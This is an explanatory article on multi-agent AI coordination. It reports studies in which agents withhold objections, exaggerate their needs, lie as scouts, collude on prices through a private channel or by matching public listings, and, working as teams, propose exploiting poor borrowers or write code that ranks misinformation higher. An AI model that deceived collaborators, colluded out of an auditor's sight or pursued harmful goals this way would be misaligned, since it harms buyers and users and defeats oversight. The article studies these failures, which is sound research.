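On three such tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 23% of the time after discussion, compared with 73% for single agents with all the facts. People had the same trouble, scoring 39% and 60% respectively. Discussion helped larger groups of agents less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

The researchers then tried several remedies on 18 tasks:

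| What the groups did | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| One agent summarized everything said so far | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent shared key facts and questioned the leading option | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent stated everything it knew at the start | 93% | 98% |

The summary most resembles an ordinary shared record. It helped GPT-4.1 only a little because it contained just what the agents had chosen to mention. When agents had to disclose everything, they had no trouble combining the information. Full disclosure isn't practical in a large project, where nobody could read it all. But the more selective procedure worked nearly as well for GPT-4.1. In it, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent also stated the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain.

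A goal record could apply the same idea by requiring agents to enter what they alone know about a planned change, along with any objection, before the team accepts the change. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) supports recording objections separately. In that study, agents write down a private estimate and a public answer, which can differ. If agents publish the majority's answer despite privately disagreeing, the shared board shows a consensus that doesn't exist.

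Simply appointing a critic is less reliable. Instructing one agent to disagree raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49% but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%. Better models may need less help of this kind, since groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did well in Anthropic's test without any special procedure.

### Misstated goals

If agents work for different users, a record that sets priorities gives them a reason to exaggerate. In the earlier schema-change example, the group did best if A made its 6-point repair and B built the simple interface, worth 7 points instead of 10. But if B hides that it could build the simple version, A will keep to the schedule, so B's user gains 3 points and A's user loses 6.

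One remedy from auction theory is to charge each agent for the loss its claim imposes on others. If B's claim prevents the repair, B pays 6 points and ends up with 4, when it could have had 7 by being honest. The charge has to come out of something B's user values, such as money or a share of the computing budget. The remedy also assumes that agents don't agree on their claims in advance.

Other agents may be able to catch false claims. Anthropic tested this by having one agent make a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned that any of them might lie. Because the reports overlapped, a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% at higher rates of lying, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. In a goal record, however, each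 agent is often the only source on what its user needs, so there may be no second report to check its claims against.

*Solving coordination won't solve alignment*, an essay on multi-agent systems, lists tools that could help AI agents trust each other: cryptographic proof of which program an agent is running, stakes held by a third party, and logs that others can audit. Each has limits. Proof that B runs an approved program doesn't show that B's deadline is real. A stake works only if someone can later find out whether B's claim was true. If B gains 3 points by lying and has a one in four chance of being caught, the stake must be more than 12 points to make honesty the better choice. Logs help people discover a false claim afterward, if someone reads them.

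### Agents that fix prices

Information that helps teammates coordinate can also help sellers coordinate when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each aiming to maximize its own profit. They all paid the same wholesale price. Buyers in such a market go to the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is barely above wholesale.

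When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. Nobody had told them to collude, but colluding served their goal.

Without the messaging channel, the agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. An auditor who read their messages would have caught the earlier explicit agreement but not this price matching. A record in which competing sellers publish their goals and planned prices would make matching even easier.

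The safest design is probably to limit what each agent can read. Agents from one company can share their full plans with each other, while agents from competing companies exchange only what a transaction requires. A market operator could also publish prices late or only as averages, though this would make it harder for buyers to compare offers. Incentives are difficult to fix because collusion is profitable for every agent taking part, so the penalty has to come from outside the group, as when a competition authority fines a cartel.

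### Effective teams with a bad goal

Even honest agents with a common plan can do harm if the plan is bad. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams of the same model 12 tasks in which acting unethically could bring better business results. Ten tasks required a consulting proposal and were based on cases in which US authorities had penalized companies. The other two required a program, one to recommend news articles, where false stories attracted more readers, and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

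A panel of language models scored the proposals separately for business value and ethics, on scales from 1 to 7. The ethics criteria came from the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its models, so a low ethics score means the model departed from the principles it was trained on. The researchers measured the software's results directly, for instance by counting false articles and missed cases of sepsis.

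With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals, but their proposals scored 2.9 points lower on the ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received high ethics scores, but excluding refusals still left a gap of 2.3 points. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also judged the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

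In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from customers, many of them poor, who kept extending their loans. A single agent refused to target vulnerable people and proposed financial education and fairer loans instead. A team of agents recommended finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and documenting a justification in case regulators objected.

The transcripts suggest that concern for ethics got lost when the team divided up the work. Agents with broad roles raised objections, but those responsible for a financial projection or a web search just completed their tasks. Some agents stopped emailing colleagues who objected. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

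Writing the goal down didn't necessarily help. In one run of the news task, the team's documentation listed minimizing misinformation as a goal, but another agent wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were more likely to be false. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation. A single agent on the same task wrote a penalty for misinformation into its code and ended up with 20%, still far above the assignment's 5% limit. This is one example that the researchers selected, but it shows that a team's actions can contradict its explicit goal.

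A goal structure could address this failure by attaching the limit on misinformation to every sub-goal it affects, together with a test that the ranking code must pass. The study didn't try that, but it found that simple forms of extra review didn't close the gap.

The results also depend on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared for the proposals and the sepsis task but stayed the same size for the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, in GPT-4.1's case because single agents also scored badly. So the study shows that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, but not that teams usually do.

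Shen and colleagues created 90 consulting teams of different shapes and sizes, and told some of the agents to ignore ethics. They then looked for the teams that no other team beat on business value or ethics without doing worse on the other. In every one of these, either all the agents had been told to ignore ethics or none had. The researchers take this as a sign that teams do better when their agents have the same incentives, which seems to hold whether or not the shared goal is a good one.

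### Why coordination doesn't solve alignment

Some people hope that progress on coordination will also make AI safer. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* responds to a version of this idea posted on social media. According to the post, a very advanced AI could coordinate many agents only if it knew which of them shared its goals, so it would have to solve the alignment problem, roughly the problem of making AI systems want what their makers intend.

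The essay replies that alignment is difficult because people don't know how to shape what a new mind wants or how to oversee a mind more capable than their own, and that these problems rarely arise in a team of agents. An AI that delegates work to copies of itself faces neither problem, because the copies already exist and are no smarter than it is. Unrelated AI systems can rely on contracts, reputations and audits, much as people with conflicting goals cooperate under laws without first agreeing on what everyone should value.

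An AI that built a smarter successor would face the alignment problem, but the essay argues that agents can get most of the benefits of teamwork without building one. An AI that only follows instructions would also build a successor without caring what the successor wanted. The author thinks such AIs are at least as likely as ones that scheme to protect their own goals, but calls this estimate highly contestable. The author also accepts that some coordination tools could be useful in alignment research.

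It offers an argument and no experiments, and it may underestimate how hard it is for copies to work together. But its main objection would still apply if they coordinated better. In the news task, a team that followed its plan perfectly would still have promoted false stories if its owner had asked only for as many readers as possible.
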